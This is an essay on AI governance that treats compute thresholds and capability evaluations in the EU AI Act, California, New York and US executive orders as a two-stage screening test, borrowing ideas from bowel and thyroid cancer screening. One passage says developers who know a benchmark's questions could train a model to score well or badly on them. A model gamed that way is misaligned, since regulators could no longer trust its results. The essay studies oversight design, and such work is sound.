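# Designing Tiered Screening for Dangerous AI Models Using Lessons from Medical Screening Programmes

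## Screening tests and the rules that decide which AI models get scrutiny

Tiered screening is a way to find a rare condition in a large population. Everyone takes a cheap test, and those who test positive have a slower, more expensive examination to establish whether they have the condition. In bowel cancer screening, for example, people with no symptoms use a home kit to collect a stool sample and post it to a laboratory, which checks it for traces of blood. Most samples contain none, and the people who sent them wait for the next round. The rest are invited to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and can take tissue for analysis. The stool test does not diagnose cancer, since blood in the stool has many harmless causes and some tumours do not bleed on the day of the sample. Screening programmes use it to decide who should be offered a colonoscopy, because few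 health services could offer one to everybody.

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to sort AI models in a comparable way. Developers release far more models each year than any authority could examine closely, and probably only a small number of them could contribute to severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Legislators have therefore written rules that pick out a small group of models for extra duties, mostly based on the amount of computation used to train them. A rule that decides which AI models or developers fall under a set of obligations is called a *coverage trigger*. If a designer treats the trigger as a screening test, the questions that epidemiologists ask about stool tests also apply to it, including how many real cases it misses, how many of its alarms are false, and what happens to a model after an alarm.

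### How to describe the accuracy of a test

The *target condition* is what a screening programme is trying to find. In bowel screening, it is cancer or a growth likely to become cancer. For AI, it is a model able to contribute to severe harm, or a "dangerous" model for short. A test's accuracy is measured against the *reference standard*, the best available way of establishing whether the target condition is present. For bowel cancer, this is colonoscopy with analysis of the tissue. AI has no equally settled reference standard, so every accuracy figure for a coverage trigger is an estimate.

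Two numbers describe the test itself. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly dangerous models that the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless models that it leaves unflagged. A dangerous model that the test misses is a *false negative*, and a harmless model that it flags is a *false positive*. A test that flags every model has a sensitivity of 100% but is useless, so a sensitivity figure means little without the matching specificity.

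Many tests return a measurement, and someone has to choose the *cut-off*, the value above which the test counts as positive. If higher values go with more danger, a lower cut-off flags more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones. A regulator can move the cut-off to miss fewer dangerous models or to flag fewer harmless ones, but needs a better test to do both.

Two further numbers depend on the population being screened. The *base rate*, which medicine calls prevalence, is the share of that population that has the target condition. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. People often confuse it with sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous models that are flagged, because both sound like "how often the test is right about danger". Positive predictive value can be very low even when sensitivity is high.

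A programme with more than one test also needs a rule for combining the results. The *all-positive rule* flags a case only if every test is positive, while the *any-positive rule* flags it if at least one is. Under the all-positive rule, a harmless model has to look dangerous on every test to cause a false alarm, so specificity rises or at worst stays the same. But a dangerous model escapes if any test misses it, so the *net sensitivity*, meaning the sensitivity of the whole sequence, can never exceed that of the least sensitive test. The any-positive rule catches more of the dangerous models but lowers *net specificity*. Tiered screening follows the all-positive rule, since a case that tests negative on the cheap first-stage test never reaches the more expensive confirmatory test. How much the second test helps depends on *conditional dependence*, the tendency of two tests to err on the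 same cases.

### Bayes' rule and one worked example

A regulator who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the flagged model is dangerous. Sensitivity runs the other way: it gives the chance of an alarm for a model that is dangerous. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, converts one into the other:

P(dangerous | flagged) = P(flagged | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(flagged)

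The vertical bar stands for "given that". On the right, P(flagged | dangerous) is the sensitivity and P(dangerous) is the base rate. Flags have two origins, the dangerous models that the test catches and the harmless models that it flags by mistake, so P(flagged) is a sum of two terms. With that sum written out, the rule becomes a formula for the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

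Suppose a trigger screens 1,000 models, 10 of which are dangerous, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92. These figures are invented. The trigger flags 90% of the 10 dangerous models, which is 9, and 8% of the 990 harmless ones, which is about 79.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 79 | 88 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 911 | 912 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

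If 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a trigger that flags 90% of dangerous models and 8% of harmless ones raises about 88 alarms, of which only 9, or about 10%, are right. Most alarms are false because there are 99 times as many harmless models as dangerous ones. The trigger still classifies 92% of all models correctly, but overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a trigger that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

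The odds form of Bayes' rule is quicker to use. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a base rate of 10 in 1,000 means prior odds of 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (1 − specificity). In the example it is 0.90 / 0.08 = 11.25, so a dangerous model is 11.25 times as likely as a harmless one to set off the trigger. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 11.25 gives posterior odds of about 1 to 8.8, which is again a probability of about 10%.

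This form separates the test's contribution from the population's. If 100 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same trigger would turn prior odds of 1 to 9 into 1.25 to 1, and about 56% of its alarms would be right. If only one model were dangerous, about 1% would be right. For half of the alarms to be right at a base rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio has to be 99, which requires a specificity of just over 0.99 if sensitivity stays at 0.90. Few cheap tests reach that level, which is the usual reason for adding a second test. The posterior odds after the trigger become the prior odds for the second test, provided that evaluators measure the second test's accuracy among models the trigger has already flagged.

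One of the 912 unflagged models in the bottom row of the table is dangerous, so an unflagged model has roughly a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% before the test. That risk would be acceptable in bowel screening, since the next round may find a tumour that this one missed. Whether missing one dangerous AI model is tolerable depends on how much harm it could do before anyone checks it again.

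### Training compute and capability evaluations

To train an AI model, a developer processes a large amount of data and adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numerical values, until the model performs well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this process requires. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is a total, while a computer's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. According to the paper, one NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI training, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week at its rated speed. The two cut-offs in current law are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. At the A100's rated speed, a developer would need about 53,000 of these processors for a week to reach the first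 cut-off and ten times as many to reach the second.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, reports that there is no agreed standard for which compute to count. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data. Developers then improve the model through fine-tuning and other steps. Heim and Koessler would leave these steps out of the count because they usually add only about 1% to the total and because many downstream developers repeat them on the same model. But they also report estimates that these steps can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Measured compute may therefore barely change while the model becomes considerably more capable.

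A *capability evaluation* directly tests what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. Evaluators may ask the model questions that normally take an expert to answer, or place it in an isolated copy of a computer network and see whether it can break into the machines there. The result depends heavily on *elicitation*, the evaluators' effort to bring out the model's full ability with tools, prompts or further training. A poor score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators failed to bring it out. Evaluations also require skilled staff and an existing model, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training begins.

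### Compute as an "initial filter"

Heim and Koessler base their proposal on this difference. They argue that regulators should use a compute threshold as an "initial filter" to pick out models for oversight and further scrutiny, and that other evidence, including capability evaluations, should then determine which safety measures a developer has to take. They accept that capability is the better proxy for risk, but argue that an initial filter needs a measurement that is easy to make and available early, and that capability evaluations don't meet either requirement. They add that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the processors, can check compute, that it is hard to reduce without also weakening the model, and that a compute threshold spares small developers because compute rises with the cost of training. They would allow precautionary safety measures based on compute alone,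 provided the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

The law journal article takes much the same view, describing the threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. However, a 2024 paper by Sara Hooker, which Heim and Koessler cite, questions compute as a proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon become obsolete. The evidence on how closely compute tracks capability bears on the choice of the first-stage test.

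The proposal, a filter followed by evaluations, has the structure of a two-stage screening programme, but Heim and Koessler's summary of it does not draw on medicine. They warn that a low threshold may be "overinclusive" and a high one "underinclusive", but the summary gives no rate for either error and no base rate. Without those figures, readers can agree that the design sounds sensible but cannot tell whether one alarm in two is right or one in two hundred.

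### The first compute threshold: Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect. Companies had to notify the US federal government of any ongoing or planned work on models above 10^26 training operations. They also had to report how they protected the model weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run the model) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. In screening terms, the order supplied a first-stage test and left the follow-up to the companies, which examined their own models and reported the results. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, but state law still uses its 10^26 cut-off.

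### The European Union: a presumption that the developer can rebut

The European Union has the most elaborate coverage rule. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model can enter this class if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Recital 111 describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

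The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The recital describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and it counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as for pre-training. This count is broader than the one Heim and Koessler recommend. The Commission must amend the threshold, and supplement it with benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes that necessary.

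Article 52, also on the European Commission's site, sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it, which can happen before training has finished. The provider may submit arguments with the notification that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines clarify that a provider can contest the presumption by reference to the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

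The Commission can also designate a model that the compute test left out, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria are in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows that the list opens with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute, and that the recital adds others, such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

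The European rule therefore contains most of the parts of a screening programme. The 10^25 presumption is a first-stage test. Designation by the Commission can catch that test's false negatives, which makes entry into the class an any-positive rule, because either high compute or a Commission decision is enough. The rebuttal resembles a confirmatory test, since it can remove a harmless model that the compute test has flagged.

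However, a person with a positive stool test does not have a cancer diagnosis until a doctor finds a tumour, whereas a model above 10^25 FLOP carries the classification by default and its provider must make the case for removing it. This protects sensitivity, because an inconclusive argument leaves the model under supervision. But harmless models also stay in the class whenever their providers cannot prove them harmless or do not think it worth the trouble.

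After a model is classified, its provider must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against theft. The evaluations affect what the provider has to do about the risks, but do not in themselves decide whether the model remains in the class. A medical diagnosis normally settles both whether a patient has a disease and what to do about it, whereas the European scheme uses the rebuttal for the first kind of question and the compulsory evaluation for the second.

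The rule is current law. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed other parts of the Act but did not change Articles 51 and 52. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the duties. The European Commission, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, says it can request access to a model for evaluation, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and order a model to be withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can therefore now carry out the confirmatory test itself if it chooses.

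### California and New York: compute and revenue

California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same measurement with a higher cut-off. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one built from broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. According to the National Law Review, the law has applied since 1 January 2026, and some provisions take effect on 1 January 2027.

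A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore positive under the European rule and negative under the Californian one. The European cut-off flags every model that the Californian one would, plus others, so for any given danger its sensitivity is at least as high and its specificity is no higher. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute grows about fourfold a year. If that pace holds, the largest training runs will grow tenfold, the gap between the two cut-offs, in about 20 months.

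All frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. For those duties, the law applies an all-positive rule to compute and revenue. But revenue tells us little about whether a model is dangerous, only whether its developer can afford to comply. Adding revenue to the rule can only reduce the number of models covered, and it excludes dangerous and harmless ones alike if their developers are small. The legislature seems to have recognised this. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

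California leaves the second stage, confirmatory testing, to the developer. A large frontier developer's framework has to describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, acts on the results, and uses third parties in the assessment. The developer chooses the test, sets its cut-off, interprets the result and publishes a summary in its transparency report. A good result may reduce the precautions, but the model stays covered by the law because the definition of a frontier model makes no exception for models that prove harmless.

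By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that set the law's trigger. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler prefer compute for much the same reasons, and these criteria could be used to specify almost any first-stage test. But they concern convenience, and the department could satisfy all of them without finding out how many dangerous models the definitions miss.

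New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same coverage, but as of early December 2026 it is not yet in force. The Governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same two conditions, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. In a screening programme, they would be an unscreened group, because the exemption applies however much compute they use.

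New York goes further than California by requiring large developers to register. They must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of those that have filed. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. Such a register is useful for screening as well as enforcement because it gives the authority a count of the companies that the trigger has flagged. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

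### Executive Order 14409: a classified test of cyber capability

Federal policy has since moved away from compute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructs several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes that determination in consultation with other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this section does not authorise compulsory licensing, although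 *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what has grown out of it as a de facto licensing system.

Executive Order 14409 screens models with a capability evaluation, whereas the other rules use compute. The evaluation is closer to the target condition, so it should reduce both false positives and false negatives. A harmless model that used enormous compute need not be covered, and a small model with exceptional hacking skills could be. But the evaluation tests only for cyberattack capability, so it would miss a model that could help to build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

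The order also has no first-stage test that applies to every model. Developers choose whether to submit their models. A medical counterpart would be a specialist clinic that accepts people who refer themselves. Its doctors may be excellent at diagnosis but learn nothing about people who don't come in. However good the NSA's benchmark is, the sensitivity of the whole arrangement can be no higher than the share of dangerous models whose developers take part.

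Nobody outside the process can check the benchmark either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner still listed which models it covers as an open question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent party can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers, act as third-party assessors, while the agencies still make the final decision.

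Keeping parts of such a benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government keep its classified tests and add a public screen, based on compute or capability and revised over time, so that developers know whether they are under review. The federal scheme lacks a first stage, and this screen would provide one.

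## Defining a dangerous model and estimating how common it is

Health services decide whether a disease is worth screening for before they choose a test. They usually start from ten principles that James Wilson, a medical officer at the British Ministry of Health, and Gunnar Jungner, head of clinical chemistry at a hospital in Gothenburg, wrote for the World Health Organization in 1968. By then, new tests could find disease in people who felt well, and the two men worried that doctors would adopt these tests without checking that anyone benefited. Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues, in *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age*, quote the two men's aims, which were to treat people whose disease had gone undetected and to avoid harming people who needed no treatment. Wilson and Jungner warned that achieving both was "far from simple though sometimes it may appear deceptively easy".

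An AI regulator also aims to catch dangerous models and leave harmless ones alone. The principles are therefore a reasonable checklist for a coverage trigger, although AI meets only some of them.

### The Wilson and Jungner criteria applied to AI

*Half a Century of Wilson & Jungner* (Sturdy, Miller and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the list of screening criteria. The disease should be an important problem, with a natural history that doctors understand and a recognisable latent or early stage. There should be a suitable test that people find acceptable, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, an accepted treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be in proportion to other medical spending, and the search for cases should continue indefinitely.

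Many committees have since rewritten the list. Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018), in *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, found 41 versions containing 367 separate principles and condensed them to 12. Six of the 12 concern how the programme is run, compared with three of the original ten. The new list also adds that the condition should be "well-defined", which is the hardest requirement to meet for AI. The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* has 20 items and is stricter about evidence.

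The UK committee judges the importance of a disease by its frequency, its severity or both, so a rare disease can qualify if it is serious enough. Dangerous AI models can qualify in the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems as examples of possible harms, and describes the last as more speculative. But the committee also expects health authorities to know how common a disease is and how it develops, and no regulator knows either of these things about dangerous models.

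AI fits the requirement for an early stage better. Bowel cancer suits screening because a growth can remain in the bowel for years before it causes symptoms. The equivalent for AI is the period between the end of training and release, when the developer has a working model that few outsiders can use. This period doesn't cover every danger, since a thief can steal the weights before release and developers can make a model more capable afterwards. A single examination before release is therefore not enough, and Wilson and Jungner concluded the same about screening for disease.

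A developer can also treat a dangerous model, by blocking harmful requests, restricting who may use it, protecting its weights better or holding it back. But the UK committee wants proof that early treatment leads to better outcomes than usual care, and high-quality randomised trials showing that the whole programme reduces deaths or illness. No such trials exist for AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one with a few dozen large models. Timing also matters more than it does for most diseases, because a developer can't recall copies of a model's weights after publishing them.

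The policy on whom to treat exists only in part. By 2024, according to Koessler and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies linking particular capabilities to specific safety measures. At a Seoul summit that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had reduced it. A screening programme would need one policy for all developers, but each company writes its own thresholds, so two developers could find the same capability in their models and respond differently.

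Screening AI models fails one British criterion that is not in the 1968 list. The UK National Screening Committee will not consider a programme that offers no prospect of benefit to the person screened. When an AI model is screened, its developer bears the cost, while the benefit goes mainly to people the model might otherwise have harmed. Testing donated blood is a closer medical comparison, because it protects the recipient and not the donor. However, Executive Order 14409 lets developers decide whether to have their models screened, a choice that blood banks don't give donors.

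When a disease fails several screening criteria, health services normally do not screen for it. Sturdy and colleagues quote three screening specialists who wrote, "All screening programmes do harm. Some do good as well". Patients who are not screened can still see a doctor when they have symptoms. That fallback is weaker for AI, where the first sign of a dangerous model might be a successful attack. It seems more sensible to treat the unmet criteria as a list of things to develop, starting with a definition of a dangerous model.

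### Capability, access or risk

"A model able to contribute to severe harm" describes the target condition well enough but is too vague to test for. It could refer to what the model can do, what it can do for the people able to use it, or the harm that will probably result.

An example with invented figures shows how these meanings differ. Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt one kind of major attack, that 1% of them succeed without AI, and that a new model would raise the success rate to 3% for groups that use it. If all 20 groups can use the model, it adds 0.4 successful attacks a year (20 × 0.02). If the developer restricts access so that only two of them can use it, it adds 0.04. The model is equally capable in both cases, but it adds only a tenth as much risk in the second.

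Under a definition based on capability, the model is dangerous in both cases. Capability is a property of the model itself, so evaluators can test for it before release. Koessler and colleagues also consider capability easier to evaluate than risk. But they point out that companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that is. The resulting thresholds can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

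Adding access to the definition ties it more closely to actual harm. The Seoul commitments allow this, since companies can define thresholds by safeguards and deployment contexts as well as by capabilities. But access is an unstable target for screening, because a developer can open a restricted model to the public in a day, and a thief can do so without the developer's consent. Taken literally, the definition would also classify every unreleased model as harmless, even though screening is most useful before release.

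A regulator ultimately cares about estimated risk, and older industries set limits on it directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Such limits put different dangers on one scale, so a regulator could be equally strict about biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also stop a company from waiting until it has seen an estimate to decide what risk is acceptable.

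Koessler and colleagues nevertheless call risk estimates for AI "highly unreliable". The calculation above would require knowing how many groups intend an attack, how competent they are and how well prepared their targets are. A company that must stay under a limit also has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

Their solution is to use risk to choose the capability that evaluators should test for. A regulator or company first sets a limit on acceptable risk. Analysts then trace how a capability could lead to harm and estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to release a model. The risk estimate informs the threshold but does not alone determine it, because the estimate may be badly wrong. Compute is not part of the definition and serves only as the initial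 filter.

This is probably the best definition available, because evaluators can test for it and the regulator can explain the choice of threshold. The regulator should write a separate definition for each danger, because a model can be expert at hacking and useless at biology. The dangers will also have different base rates, just as bowel cancer and lung cancer do.

### Why AI has no firm reference standard

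A pathologist can see disease directly in tumour tissue, but evaluators of an AI model have nothing comparable to examine. Testing directly whether a model can help terrorists would mean giving it to terrorists, so evaluators have to use safer substitutes, such as expert questions and simulated networks, and then judge how far the results carry over to real attacks.

These substitutes are better at confirming danger than at ruling it out. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network has some ability to hack, but one that fails may only have been poorly elicited. Colonoscopy can miss a growth too, but doctors have repeated the procedure on enough patients to know roughly how often. Nobody knows how often the best available AI evaluation misses a dangerous model.

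Waiting to see whether a flagged model is used in an attack doesn't settle whether it was dangerous either. If the developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. Medicine has a milder form of this problem, which Wilson and Jungner anticipated. As Sturdy and colleagues explain, once a screening test has become the accepted standard of care, researchers face ethical limits on the further evidence they can collect about it.

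Small errors in the reference standard can badly distort a trigger's apparent accuracy. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that the reference standard correctly labels all 10 but also labels 1% of the 990 harmless models as dangerous. It then labels about 20 models as dangerous, half of them wrongly. A perfect trigger would flag only the 10 dangerous models, so its sensitivity would appear to be about 50% when measured against this reference standard. A regulator might then replace it with a worse trigger.

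Medical researchers who lack a definitive test sometimes ask a panel of experts to judge each case on all the evidence. A similar panel could serve as a provisional reference standard for AI if its members do not know whether the trigger flagged the model. Otherwise the trigger would influence the verdict that the regulator later uses to measure the trigger's accuracy.

### Overdiagnosis and thyroid cancer in South Korea

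Even a perfect reference standard would not prevent *overdiagnosis*, which means finding a real condition that would never have caused harm. The test result is correct, but it is a mistake to assume that everyone who has the disease needs treatment.

The best-known example is thyroid cancer in South Korea. The national cancer screening programme that began in 1999 did not include the thyroid, but clinics offered a neck ultrasound as an extra for $30 to $50. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) uses national registry figures to show that new cases rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012. The country had the highest rate of thyroid cancer in the world.

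Ahn, Kim and Welch argued in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014) that the cancers had been there all along. Their main evidence, as reported in the ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, was that diagnoses had increased 15-fold since 1993 while the death rate had stayed flat. If early detection had been saving lives during a real epidemic, Welch said, deaths would have fallen or risen more slowly. Nearly all the tumours that screening found were papillary cancers, most of which never produce symptoms.

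Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, reached the same conclusion from the medical records of 5,796 patients. Tumours smaller than 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the increase between 1999 and 2008. Screening had found 15% of the sampled tumours in 1999 and 56% in 2008, and the median size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. The rate of cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body hardly changed. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports a pattern consistent with this conclusion, in which people with high incomes were screened and diagnosed more often, but people with low incomes had higher mortality.

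Nearly all the patients had treatment, according to The ASCO Post. About two-thirds had radical surgery to remove the thyroid and need replacement hormones for the rest of their lives. Among more than 15,000 people who had surgery, 11% developed a shortage of the hormone that regulates calcium and 2% had paralysed vocal cords.

Oh and colleagues found that deaths per head of population had been declining since 2002 among men and 2004 among women, so mortality was not quite flat. But the decline began when the number of diagnoses was still far below its peak, so early detection is unlikely to explain much of it.

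The death rate among diagnosed patients, by contrast, fell and then rose. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.94 deaths per 1,000 patients per year among people diagnosed in 2005, 0.76 among those diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. This partly reflects who gets diagnosed. When doctors diagnose many harmless tumours, the average patient is healthier and the death rate per patient falls, even if treatment saves nobody. When they stop looking for small tumours, the rate rises again. But Kim and colleagues also raise the possibility that doctors have begun to overlook some high-risk patients, so a programme that tries to correct overdiagnosis could start to miss dangerous cases.

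The AI counterpart is a model with a real dangerous capability that adds nothing to what is already available. Suppose an evaluation correctly finds that a new model can explain a difficult step in making a toxin, but anyone can already download an older model that explains it equally well. In the calculation with the 20 groups, the success rate would be 3% with or without the new model, so restricting it would prevent no attacks. A fixed capability threshold will produce more such cases over time as once-rare abilities become common.

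There are two reasons to be careful with this argument. First, the danger of a model depends on which other models people can use, whereas the danger of a tumour does not depend on other patients. The first model to reach a capability may be dangerous, and an identical one released a month later may not be. Second, two developers could each defend a release by pointing to the other's model, so neither would have to restrict its own. A regulator could reduce this second problem by comparing a new model only with things that nobody can withdraw, such as published weights and textbooks, and not with rival services whose owners could still restrict them.

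Overdiagnosis is also much harder to detect in AI. Korean researchers could compare trends in diagnoses and deaths across a whole country. An AI regulator would have to compare a few dozen flagged models with a handful of serious incidents, many of them involving several models or no identifiable model.

### How common are dangerous models?

The denominator of the base rate depends on which models the programme screens. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models. It covers only a small part of what developers have released, but it can stand in for the set of models screened by a programme that includes every public model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute by May of that year.

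Epoch AI has published a list of models above the European cut-off of 10^25 FLOP, covering releases up to mid-2025. Its staff checked recent releases from companies with enough hardware for large training runs, the top scorers on benchmarks and the most-downloaded large models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They identified 33 models above the cut-off and could not confidently rule out another 22. Many developers do not disclose their compute, so Epoch AI inferred some of the figures from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It counted all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a regulator who counted each version separately would get a higher total.

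On the list, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26, the cut-off in California and New York. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, and the true figure could be below the cut-off. Eight other models on the list have no numerical estimate, so some of them may also be above the cut-off.

The numerator is harder to establish, because nobody can count the truly dangerous models without a reference standard. The nearest substitute is the number of models that developers or governments have treated as dangerous. Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case on Epoch AI's list. Anthropic released it in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological weapons with ChatGPT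 agent that July, which was too late for the list. A count for 2026 would need to include later releases and any models that the US government has classed as covered frontier models under its unpublished framework.

The table below is an illustration, not a measurement. It uses a numerator of one, for Claude Opus 4, so that the numerator and denominators cover roughly the same period. The last column applies to each group a test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, the same as the invented trigger in the earlier worked example.

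| Models screened | Number of models | Base rate with one dangerous model | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models in Epoch AI's database | More than 3,700 | About 0.03% | About 0.3% |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 | About 0.3% | About 3% |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 3% | 26% |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 50% | 92% |

If a regulator applied this test to the whole database, about one in 330 alarms would be right. If it tested only the models above 10^25 FLOP, about one in four alarms would be right. The compute cut-off is an inexpensive first stage that makes the second test more useful by removing thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. The 3% in the third row is also the positive predictive value of the 10^25 cut-off. The cut-off's sensitivity can't be calculated from the table, because that would require looking for dangerous models below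 the cut-off.

The numerator could be too high or too low. Anthropic acted as a precaution and had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold, so a strict count might be zero. But a developer that never runs a serious evaluation never reports a dangerous capability, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a model is safe. If four more of the 33 models were dangerous, the base rate in that group would be 15%, and two-thirds of the alarms would be correct.

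The figure for the top group is the least certain. A standard 95% confidence interval for one case in two models runs from about 1% to 99%, and even that assumes the two models are a random sample, which they are not. The group has also grown since then, and in May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Still, the example shows that the base rate among the largest models could plausibly be hundreds of times higher than among AI models in general.

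A high base rate also makes a negative result less reassuring. A model that the test did not flag would have about a 0.3% chance of being dangerous in the group above 10^25 FLOP, but almost a 10% chance in the group above 10^26. Few regulators would accept the higher risk for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. If the base rate in the group above 10^26 is close to one in two, regulators would do better to skip the cheap second test and give every model in that group a full evaluation, which is affordable as long as the group is small.

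## Counting the cost of false alarms

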